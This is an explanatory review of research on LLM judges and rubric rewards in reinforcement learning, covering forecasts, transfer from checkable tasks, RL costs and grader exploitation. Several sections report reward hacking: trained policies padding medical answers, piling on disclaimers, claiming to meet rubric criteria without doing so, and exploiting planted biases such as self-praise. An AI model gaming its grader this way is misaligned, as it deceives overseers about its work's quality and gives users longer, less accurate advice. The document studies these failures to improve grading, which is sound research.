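Developers also use judges in agentic training. The report *AgentOmnia* (2026) describes a router that sends each attempt to fixed rules, a rubric judge or both. Its developers choose judges by how well they score answers relative to the rest of a group, which is what GRPO depends on, because they say average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most in training. For the small model *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), judges score individual turns on criteria such as whether a tool call was accurate and how much useful information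 it produced. Its developers limited this training to short, relatively easy tasks, which gave steadier training and larger gains than long or difficult ones. The model's small size may explain that difference, but results from short tasks are weak evidence about week-long assignments.

Grading at this scale takes a lot of computing, which *AgentOmnia* names as a main limit on training speed, so a grader can slow a run even when its verdicts are good. Researchers are looking for designs that need less computing. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one in which a simple classifier reads the internal state of a frozen language model and estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion, without the model generating any text.

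Many of these systems combine judges with verifiers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining verifiers for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalize mathematical solutions for bad reasoning that an answer checker misses because the final answer is correct.

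Adoption shows that developers think judged rewards are worth using. It is weaker evidence that graders will keep pace, because a company would also adopt a grader that helped for a few hundred steps and then failed. DeepSeek's experience with preference rewards for R1 was roughly like this.

### The premise in short-timeline forecasts

Some forecasts of very fast AI progress depend on graders doing much better than that. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes this assumption explicit. In March 2027 of the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain improves its models by iterated distillation and amplification. It uses far more compute than usual on each task, by running many copies or letting them think for longer, and keeps the best results. It then trains a new model to reach those results quickly, and repeats the process with the new model.

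The cycle fails if OpenBrain cannot tell which results are best. Tests and answer keys solve that problem for code and mathematics. For other work, the scenario assumes that models have become "sufficiently good at verifying more subjective things", such as the quality of finished work. The scenario still treats research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and experiments, as hard to train because feedback is slow and data are scarce.

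The group has since become more confident about the near future. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

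These forecasts account for hard-to-check work mainly through research taste. One method extrapolates the recent trend in research taste linearly, which assumes that whatever has been improving it will continue to work. In the median run of their fuller model that matches METR's estimate, AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. If that is right, models have become much better at something *AI 2027* described as hard to train, and the optimists have a strong example. However, the fuller model infers this level from the speed of progress rather than measuring it separately, and that speed may have other causes. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks more compute for experiments is a likely one.

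Tadepalli's main objection is that METR's estimate covers only AI research, so it can't show whether AI that excels there will soon surpass experts in law, medicine or business. People who expect slower progress often think the step from AI research to other fields depends on things like collecting data in those fields. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck on "fuzzy" tasks plausible, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. For this step, the forecast depends on either good graders outside AI research or skills that transfer without them, and METR's estimate doesn't provide evidence for either.

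### When the judge shares the blind spot

When a model judges its own answers, the same error can affect both the answer and the verdict. If the model has learned the false claim that a certain drug is safe for children, it may recommend the drug as the policy and then approve the recommendation as the judge. More verdicts from the same model won't help, and neither will a rubric it wrote.

A similar problem arises when the judge that tests a policy is related to the one used to train it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares two judges' scores for a policy trained on rubric rewards. Training lowered the policy's score on physicians' criteria by 8.2 points when the judge was Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader, and by 28.1 points when it was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an outside judge.

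Stricter grading by DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably isn't the whole explanation. Before training, 27.5% of the physicians' positive criteria were accepted by Doubao-lite but rejected by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training, the figure was 44% to 46% in three separate runs. Training seems to have moved the policy toward answers that the Doubao family overrates. Since both judges are models, the true size of the loss is unknown, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro may be too harsh on the kind of answer training produced. The experiment also concerns two related judges, so it doesn't show how much worse the problem gets when the policy grades itself.

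These results are somewhat encouraging because even the related judge scored the policy as worse when marking against the physicians' criteria, and the outside judge found a much larger loss. But both judges recorded gains on coverage, another of the study's measures, so detecting the decline depended on having the physicians' criteria. A developer could use judges from several families in training and hold another out as a check. Judges trained on much the same text will still share some errors, but fooling all of them at once is harder than fooling one.

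Tools can keep a judge from depending on beliefs it shares with the policy. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a search engine and a way to run code, so that they can look up a fact or repeat a calculation instead of relying on memory. The judge in the drug example could then read the prescribing guidelines. In the market analysis, it could confirm the revenue figures and find competitors the policy missed. But no source will show whether customers would switch suppliers for the reasons given, so the judge would still have to use the same judgment as the policy on that criterion.

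## The case that something other than the grader will be the limit

Pessimists and optimists about graders both assume that much of future training will depend on learned rewards. People who make the third forecast doubt that graders matter so much, for three reasons. Some expect skill learned on checkable tasks to transfer to everything else, which would leave little need for graders. Others think models lack real-world practice and can get it only through deployment. Still others think reinforcement learning requires too much compute, or too much labor to build the tasks.

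### Spillover from checkable tasks

In 2025, Toner argued that the outlook for AI depended on where developers could automatically grade answers to hard problems beyond mathematics and coding, and on how much improvement on auto-graded tasks would carry over to other work. She argued that at least one of these had to turn out quite favorably for rapid progress to continue.

She expected hand-curated task sets to supplement this spillover. Each set might hold hundreds or thousands of examples, but she did not know how broad an area each would cover. A model might learn to manage an online business from one set, or developers might need separate sets for booking flights and scheduling meetings. If each set covers a narrower area, someone has to grade more open-ended tasks.

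Later experiments have found that training on one checkable task can substantially improve performance on some others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. Its score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a coding benchmark and from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA-Diamond's science questions.

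They also calculated a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain within it. It was about 80% for other reasoning tasks and 29% for tasks that need little reasoning. The second figure overstates the improvement, because relative gains are large when the starting score is low. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from one conversational test, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. On instruction following, which matters for almost any assignment, the score rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports limited gains outside mathematics, though reinforcement learning preserved the model's other skills better than training on example solutions did.

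Spillover also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. In 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 distinct strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. The new preference helps on other tasks where the preferred strategy works, and hurts on tasks that need a strategy training has suppressed.

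Some tasks hardly benefit from training on other subjects. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems raised accuracy on a logic test to about 97%, while training on other subjects left it at roughly 30%. The suggested explanation is that models see too few such problems in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. If so, training on other subjects will help least with the kinds of work that models saw least in pretraining.

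None of these tests measures the quality of open-ended work. *Where and What to Reward?* comes closer, because it varies the prompts and the reward separately. Each run trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts. A judge then compared the model's chat responses with a reference model's on AlpacaEval. The untrained model won 4.3% of these comparisons.

| Training prompts | Rewarded for a correct final answer | Rewarded by a reward model |
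|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Questions from many fields | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Chat requests | – | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics with a verifier helped a good deal, but more training with checked answers did not close the gap with chat training. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many questions with checked answers, reached only 30.3%. Some of the reward model's advantage may come from preferences it shares with the AlpacaEval judge. When a different judge graded the answers, chat training's lead over mathematics training shrank from 31 points to 13. The chat-trained model also did almost as well on a standard mathematics test as the one trained on mathematics, scoring 79.2% against 79.8%.

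Toner's forecast also implies that training on checkable tasks should make later open-ended training more productive. One model trained on mathematics first and then on all 5,000 chat requests. It scored 48.8% on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2% for chat training alone. On a second chat benchmark, the two did about equally well. These results show no sign that the mathematics made the chat training more productive, but a fairer test would use fewer chat requests after the mathematics.

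The same experiments offer some support for the spillover camp on grader quality. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with a 3-billion-parameter one lowered the AlpacaEval score by seven points and did not lower the score on the second benchmark. Increasing the chat requests from 3,000 to 5,000 and doubling the training steps raised the AlpacaEval score by 15 points. The policy needed some learned reward to do well at chat, but at this scale more training seems to have mattered more than a larger reward model.

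Results on long agentic tasks are more encouraging. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 office tasks, each with its own checking program. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. However, they first trained the model to imitate 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, and the results don't separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning. Ritchie and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data.

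*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) avoids the first problem by using reinforcement learning alone, on 1,700 expert-built coding tasks. Scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 points. On software projects that take several hours, longer than anything in training, the model completed 5 of 20, up from 1. The paper concludes that the model mostly learned "a way of finishing work". A model that has learned to check its work before stopping should also do better at moving a company's accounts to new software. But success on coding benchmarks doesn't show that it would make better choices where no program can check them, such as which competitors to warn a client about.

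To test whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over well enough to open-ended ones, a developer could train one copy of a model only on checkable tasks and spend the same amount training another on open-ended tasks with the best available judge. Experts would then grade both copies' open-ended work. If the first copy kept up with the second as the runs got longer, better judges would add little. If it leveled off early, as the models trained on checked answers did on AlpacaEval, the developer would need learned rewards.

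### Practice that only deployment provides

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects spillover to disappoint. He argues that automating AI research will not quickly produce AI that excels at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. His argument has five steps:

1. Models become good at what they practice. Reed points out that companies still build training tasks to fix one observed weakness at a time.
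2. AI companies lack practice data for most tasks. The internet has plenty of advice about raising money for a start-up, but few records of the steps people took to do it. Coding is the main exception, because the code people post online is the work itself.
3. Learning more efficiently from data won't help where the data do not exist.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap. Models in a datacenter can't tell whether they have succeeded at a task they don't yet understand, and some of the necessary information doesn't exist until real customers, voters or rivals respond.
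5. Companies must therefore deploy models throughout the economy to get the data, or rebuild parts of the economy themselves, which would also be slow and expensive.

Reed considers the objection that a model could leave the datacenter knowing little and learn very quickly on the job. He replies that researchers could not tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

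The first step now looks too strong. Reed wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence of broad generalization from reinforcement learning. In the office-work and coding results, which came out later that year, training on one kind of task improved performance on another. These results don't refute him, since both concern work that programs can check.

The next two steps prove less than they seem to. Reed compares current training to teaching AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, from chess commentary instead of games. But AlphaZero didn't need records of human games either. It learned by playing against itself, and the rules of chess determined both what each move would do and who had won. A shortage of records is therefore insurmountable only if developers also lack a realistic simulation or a way to score the result, so the argument depends almost entirely on the fourth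 step.

That step contains two different claims. Suppose a developer had a perfect grader that could score any market analysis by what would happen if the client followed it. The policy could then practice market analysis inside the datacenter, and Reed's worry about recognizing success would no longer apply. For tasks like this, his argument is a deeper version of the argument that the grader is the bottleneck. Optimists about graders need to answer it, because a more intelligent judge may not be enough when it lacks information about how customers will react, which nobody has yet.

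Even with a perfect grader to score the final deal, a policy learning to negotiate would still need to practice against an opponent who bargains as a real person does. If the simulated opponent gives in too easily, the policy will learn tactics that fail against real people. The limit in this case is the realism of the environment rather than the accuracy of the grader.

Reed's most concrete evidence supports the view that the grader is the limit. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-Bench submissions that automated graders accept. This is a grading failure, and a developer could reduce it by paying maintainers to review code, without first deploying a model across the economy.

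An experiment on sales negotiations could distinguish between the two claims. A developer would deploy a model and record several thousand real conversations and their outcomes. One copy of the policy would keep training on the old simulated customers, with a judge retrained on the real outcomes. Another would keep the old judge but train on simulated customers rebuilt from the real conversations. If the first copy then did better with real customers, the grader was the tighter limit; if the second did better, the lack of realistic practice was.

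### Information, compute and the labor of building tasks

Even with an accurate grader and realistic tasks, reinforcement learning might cost too much. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord starts from how little information it gives a model. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, a model predicts each token and then sees the right one, which provides up to 16 bits per token early on and about 3 for most of the run.

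In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a grade, or a million on a long agentic task. On average, that grade provides one bit of information if the model had an even chance of success, and less otherwise. At a 10% chance, it provides about half a bit. Ord concludes that on the longest tasks, reinforcement learning provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

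He adds that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is far more useful than the rest. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He guesses that the shortage will make models narrow, so that they become very good at the tasks they train on but improve less at others. If he is right, the cost of reinforcement learning is also a reason to expect less improvement outside the training tasks.

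Partial credit helps a little. A score based on ten equally weighted criteria has 11 possible values, so it can carry at most about 3.5 bits. Ritchie and colleagues rewarded the fraction of criteria met because their untrained model rarely completed enough of a task to pass. This makes learning easier, but it barely reduces a millionfold difference. By giving partial credit, a more detailed grader can also relieve a shortage of information without being more accurate.

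Ord's other argument is based on benchmark charts for OpenAI's reasoning models. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses them to compare the gains from spending more compute on reinforcement learning with the gains from spending more when the model answers. Reinforcement learning typically needed 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute at the time of answering. Developers could afford such increases at first because the early runs were tiny, but Ord expected them to become impractical soon. Most further gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

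The information argument doesn't fully explain these returns. If reinforcement learning were less informative than pretraining by a constant factor, it would need more compute throughout, but each tenfold increase could still bring the same gain. Each gain would be smaller only if information per unit of compute fell during training, which does happen when the policy's answers get longer.

Epoch AI replies that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. In one published comparison, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. These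 figures make high cost look more like a delay than a limit, but they describe how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, not how much it costs to train new ones.

Developers also have to pay people to build training environments, which consist of a task, the files and tools the model works with, and a grader. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that training on one task costs $480 in compute, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Using the task five times brings the total to $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on building it would be a false economy. Mechanize has a commercial interest here because it builds environments, but Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives a compatible range of $10 to $1,000 in compute for a hard software task.

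Redwood Research calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, or 100,000 at $10,000 each. It estimates OpenAI's 2025 spending at around $30 billion, so the largest companies can afford many environments. It expects better environments to help sustain the current pace of progress without speeding it up much, because companies have been improving them all along. It also expects AI systems to do a growing share of the work of building them.

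Quality is harder to buy. The people Barber and Denain interviewed found it difficult to manage growing numbers of task builders and check their work, and preventing reward hacking takes many rounds of revision. Much of the work of building an environment therefore goes into its grader, so a developer that seems short of good environments may really be short of good graders. The 363 office tasks show that people can make some ordinary work checkable if they write a program for each task, which partly answers Toner's question about where else automatic grading is possible.

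The earlier test compares spending money on a better grader with spending the same amount on compute. It can also check the cost explanation if the compute money may go to new tasks as well. Those tasks would need graders of the same quality as the existing ones, so that only the other side of the comparison gets better grading. If experts preferred the work of the model that got the extra compute and tasks, cost would be the tighter limit.

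## What happens when a model trains for longer against a rubric

Two experiments can show whether a grader is the bottleneck. One is to train a model for longer against a fixed judge, and the other is to repeat the same training with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, ran versions of both. They found that judges credit an answer for meeting criteria that it doesn't meet and, as a separate problem, that rubrics leave out much of what makes an answer good.

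The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, they trained one policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with otherwise identical settings. For the gold score, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers using the same rubrics. Any gap between the training judge's score (the proxy reward) and the gold score therefore came from how the judges applied the criteria.

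Under the weak judge, the proxy reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then stopped rising. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. Gao and colleagues found this pattern with reward models in 2022, and untreated runs in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) show it too. Under the strong judge, the proxy reward and the panel's score stayed close together.

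HealthBench, where the weak-judge policy peaked at step 200, shows when the choice of judge began to matter. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 prompts:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The choice of judge made no difference at step 50, but by step 450 it made a difference of 0.039, half the weak-judge policy's peak gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues say that policy then lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores work out to about a fifth.) The weak judge was therefore harmless early in the run and became the bottleneck later, as the pessimists predict. But the remedy was a better judge that already existed, and optimists expect developers to keep finding better judges.

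The policy trained against the strong judge also stopped improving, at around step 350. Judging errors probably didn't cause this, since the panel largely agreed with that judge. The model may have been too small, or it may have learned what it could from these prompts. Either explanation would support the third forecast.

### The exploitation rate

A rising proxy reward mixes real improvement with grader exploitation. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check:

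exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members reject the second criterion, and two of them reject the third. The rate is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%, because the numerator includes only criteria that the whole panel rejects.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
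|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate under the weak judge could have risen without the policy getting better at exploiting it, because the rate is a share of new credits. Once a policy has made most of the real improvements within its reach, errors make up more of the new credit it gets, even if it exploits the judge no more often than before. But a developer who keeps training at that point is still mostly rewarding errors.

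The flat rates under the strong judge are good evidence against the view that longer training always makes exploitation worse. Those rates may even overstate exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 marks per subject. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, with an agreement score of 80 out of 100 in both subjects, compared with 79 to 81 for the panel members. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and about 75 in science. The panel is therefore a credible check on the weak judge, but when it disagrees with the strong judge, the strong judge may be right. The panel could also be less reliable on answers from policies trained against a judge, because the answers in this comparison came from older GPT-4 models.

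Training policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak judge increased the exploitation rate by similar amounts, about 25 points in medicine. All three reached similar proxy rewards, but the panel gave the larger policies higher scores, so their proxy–gold gap was smaller. Using a bigger model improved quality even with a poor judge, which supports the third forecast. However, 32 billion parameters is small compared with frontier models, and each setup had only one training run.

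The tasks were also easier to grade than most agentic work. Each answer was a single reply of at most 2,000 tokens, which a judge can read in full alongside the rubric. A judge of a week-long assignment would first have to find the relevant evidence among many files, so the strong judge's rates may not stay steady on such work.

### Three kinds of judging error

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described why the training judge had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main groups. One of the medical criteria, which requires an answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and so dilutes the blood, can illustrate all three:

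- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36%).** The answer says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass but leaves out the dilution. The judge accepts half of the requirement as the whole.
- **Treating something implied as stated (35%).** The answer says that mild anemia is normal in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the reason itself.
- **Matching too loosely (29%).** The answer says that pregnancy changes the blood, and the judge accepts it because the topic is right.

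GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors are basic weaknesses of judging by rubric, not quirks of one model. Related models classified the errors, so some of the similarity may reflect how those models sort them. Still, the policies did not seem to move on to stranger exploits with more training. That is mildly encouraging for optimists, because developers can work on a stable and familiar set of errors, for example by splitting compound criteria.

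Stranger exploits do appear in other experiments. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. One policy first learned to imitate answers by a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize its score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, many of the small policy's answers merely claimed to satisfy the rubric. When asked to derive a result in statistical physics, it provided no derivation but described its answer as factual, clearly labeled and "at least 7000 words long". The judge gave it full marks.

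Wang, Shi and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the suspicious answers, with instructions not to credit such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Under the original grading, all eight answers had received full marks for 41% of prompts, so GRPO could not learn from the rubric which of those answers were better.

A second policy had first learned to match the larger model's token probabilities on text the policy itself was writing, instead of imitating finished answers. It then trained against the same judge, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. Exploitation therefore depends on how the policy behaves when that training begins, as well as on the judge. The judge could detect the trick as soon as its instructions covered it, which supports the optimists in one respect, but people had to notice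 the trick before they could write those instructions.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

The exploitation rate requires three frontier models to mark every criterion, which is expensive to do throughout a run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal that uses no outside judge. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it works as follows:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test prompt.
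2. Measure how probable those answers are for the same policy with the rubric in view.
3. Measure how probable they are when the policy sees only the prompt.
4. Take the difference between the two log-probabilities, averaged per token.

If training is working, the difference between what the policy writes without the rubric and what it would write with it shrinks. This difference shrank until the end of the run under the strong judge, but under the weak judge it levelled off or grew again partway through. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The proxy reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no warning that the panel's score had stopped rising.

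In the weak-judge medical runs with the three policy sizes, stopping when this signal was at its best would have lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score. Stopping at the highest proxy reward would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. This partly answers the objection that developers need an expensive gold score to know when to stop, but the signal doesn't help them improve the model further with the same judge.

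The weak-judge policy still had much to learn. When shown the rubric, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine, about twice the policy's best score without it. Some of that advantage is trivial, because a rubric often contains facts that belong in the answer. But the gap also suggests that the policy could already write much of what the rubric rewarded, and mainly had to learn what to include.

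The signal compares the policy with its own rubric-guided answers, so it can show whether the policy is still learning to follow the rubric, but not whether following the rubric makes the answers better.

### What the rubric left out

For the second finding, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained against the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show why:

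| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training nearly tripled the length of the answers, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The longer answers covered more of the subject but also contained more false statements.

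The rubrics did little to discourage this. A language model sorted almost 13,000 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add without knowing more medicine.

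Criteria that penalize mistakes are hard to write in advance, as Gunjal and colleagues suspected. Without them, even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would reward padding. In the market analysis, a policy could earn credit by naming a dozen competitors, and it would lose nothing by obscuring the one that mattered unless the rubric had a criterion about priorities.

This finding is harder for optimists to answer than the first, because a better training judge reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. When GPT-5.4 graded overall quality without rubrics, the policies trained with the weak judge scored 2.26 points below the original model in medicine and 1.65 below it in science. Those trained with the strong judge still scored 0.95 and 0.31 points below it.

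However, the judges who worked without rubrics were still given five qualities to look for, two of which (conciseness and relevance) count directly against padding. They were also told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That seems sensible for medical advice, but a different instruction might have produced a smaller reversal. On HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics put more weight on things to avoid, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

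The answer can also depend on how much a grader charges for length. In the same run, the HealthBench rubric score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 while answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, uses this correction for length:

adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

It sets c at 0.0000294 for one version of HealthBench and 0.0000784 for another. Applied to the averages above, the smaller value would reduce the gain from 0.096 to about 0.056, and the larger would turn it into a slight loss. Neither value was chosen for these prompts, so the calculation is only illustrative, but it shows that a reasonable length penalty could erase the improvement.

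*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) concludes that its six judges rewarded answers for the criteria they covered, not for their length. All six scored longer answers to the same question higher, but models that habitually wrote more than twice as much as others scored about the same on average. Training against rubrics can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a policy trained on rubric rewards averaged 364 tokens per answer, compared with 683 for the original model.

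### Missing criteria or the way they add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar reversal but disputes the explanation. Qwen3-4B's score on physicians' criteria held out of training fell 28 points, from 54.1 to 26.0, while its score for rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1. In one example, a user writes that their baby has a fever. The trained policy replies with almost 11,000 characters and fails both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral to a doctor.

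Most of the decline came early. In a repeat of the medical runs, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. That timing is much closer to Karpathy's guess of 10 or 20 steps than the HealthBench peak at step 200 was. Both results can hold because the HealthBench score mostly measures coverage, which can keep rising after other qualities have begun to fall.

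The paper attributes this to the reward being a weighted sum of separate criteria, which lets a policy make up for missing the crucial decision by collecting easy points elsewhere. Before any training, just naming a relevant item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

To test this, the researchers kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the judge combined them. Requiring related criteria to be met together raised the final score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole list and give one overall mark raised it to 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter raised it only to 27.1. The weighted sum explains a good part of the loss, and length alone explains very little. But even the best of these policies ended 17 points below the untrained model, so Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation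 could also account for much of the loss.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge behind these gold scores, agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (0.62 versus 0.65). Judgments made without a rubric were less consistent. In medicine, two judges from different model families both preferred the untrained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, and the other preferred it in 90%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. The evidence for a general decline in quality is therefore strongest in medicine, where physicians wrote the held-out criteria, and weak in science. The writing result supports the optimists, but the paper does not explain it.

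### Planted biases

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by planting a known bias. In their training environment, CHERRL, one judge marks the answer with the rubric and a second looks for a chosen feature:

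proxy reward = rubric judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The gold score is the rubric judge's score without the bonus. On a sample, it differed from human marks by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four planted biases on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The policy exploited six of the eight:

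| Feature that earned the bonus | Exploitation began, HealthBench | Exploitation began, VerInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or blessing phrases | step 68 | never |
| Particular words | step 91 | step 116 |
| A fixed format | never | step 301 |
| Praise for its own answer | step 460 | step 478 |

They counted exploitation as having started once the average gap between proxy and gold scores passed a threshold and the feature also appeared in a large enough share of the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often. The choice of thresholds made little difference in most runs, but for the fixed format the estimated start ranged from step 301 to step 443 because the policy adopted that format gradually.

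Wang, Hao and colleagues think a policy finds a bias sooner if the feature already tends to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforces the feature along with quality. Self-praise was at first more common in poor answers, and the policy took longest to exploit it. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only six runs. In two of them, the feature had nearly the same association with quality, yet exploitation began 210 steps apart. Once the policy had found a bias, exploitation usually spread quickly. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B could produce only 66% of the time even when asked directly.

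The bias that took longest to emerge, a bonus for self-praise, did the most harm. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. A developer who checked the self-praise run at step 400 could easily have judged it safe, which supports the pessimists' warning that longer training will expose errors that shorter runs don't. The policy took longer to exploit smaller biases, but not by much. Cutting the bonus for particular words on HealthBench from 1.0 to 0.3 delayed exploitation only from step 70 to step 133. But even 0.3 is a large and perfectly consistent reward for a single feature, so these results are weak evidence of how soon a policy would find a subtler bias in a real judge.

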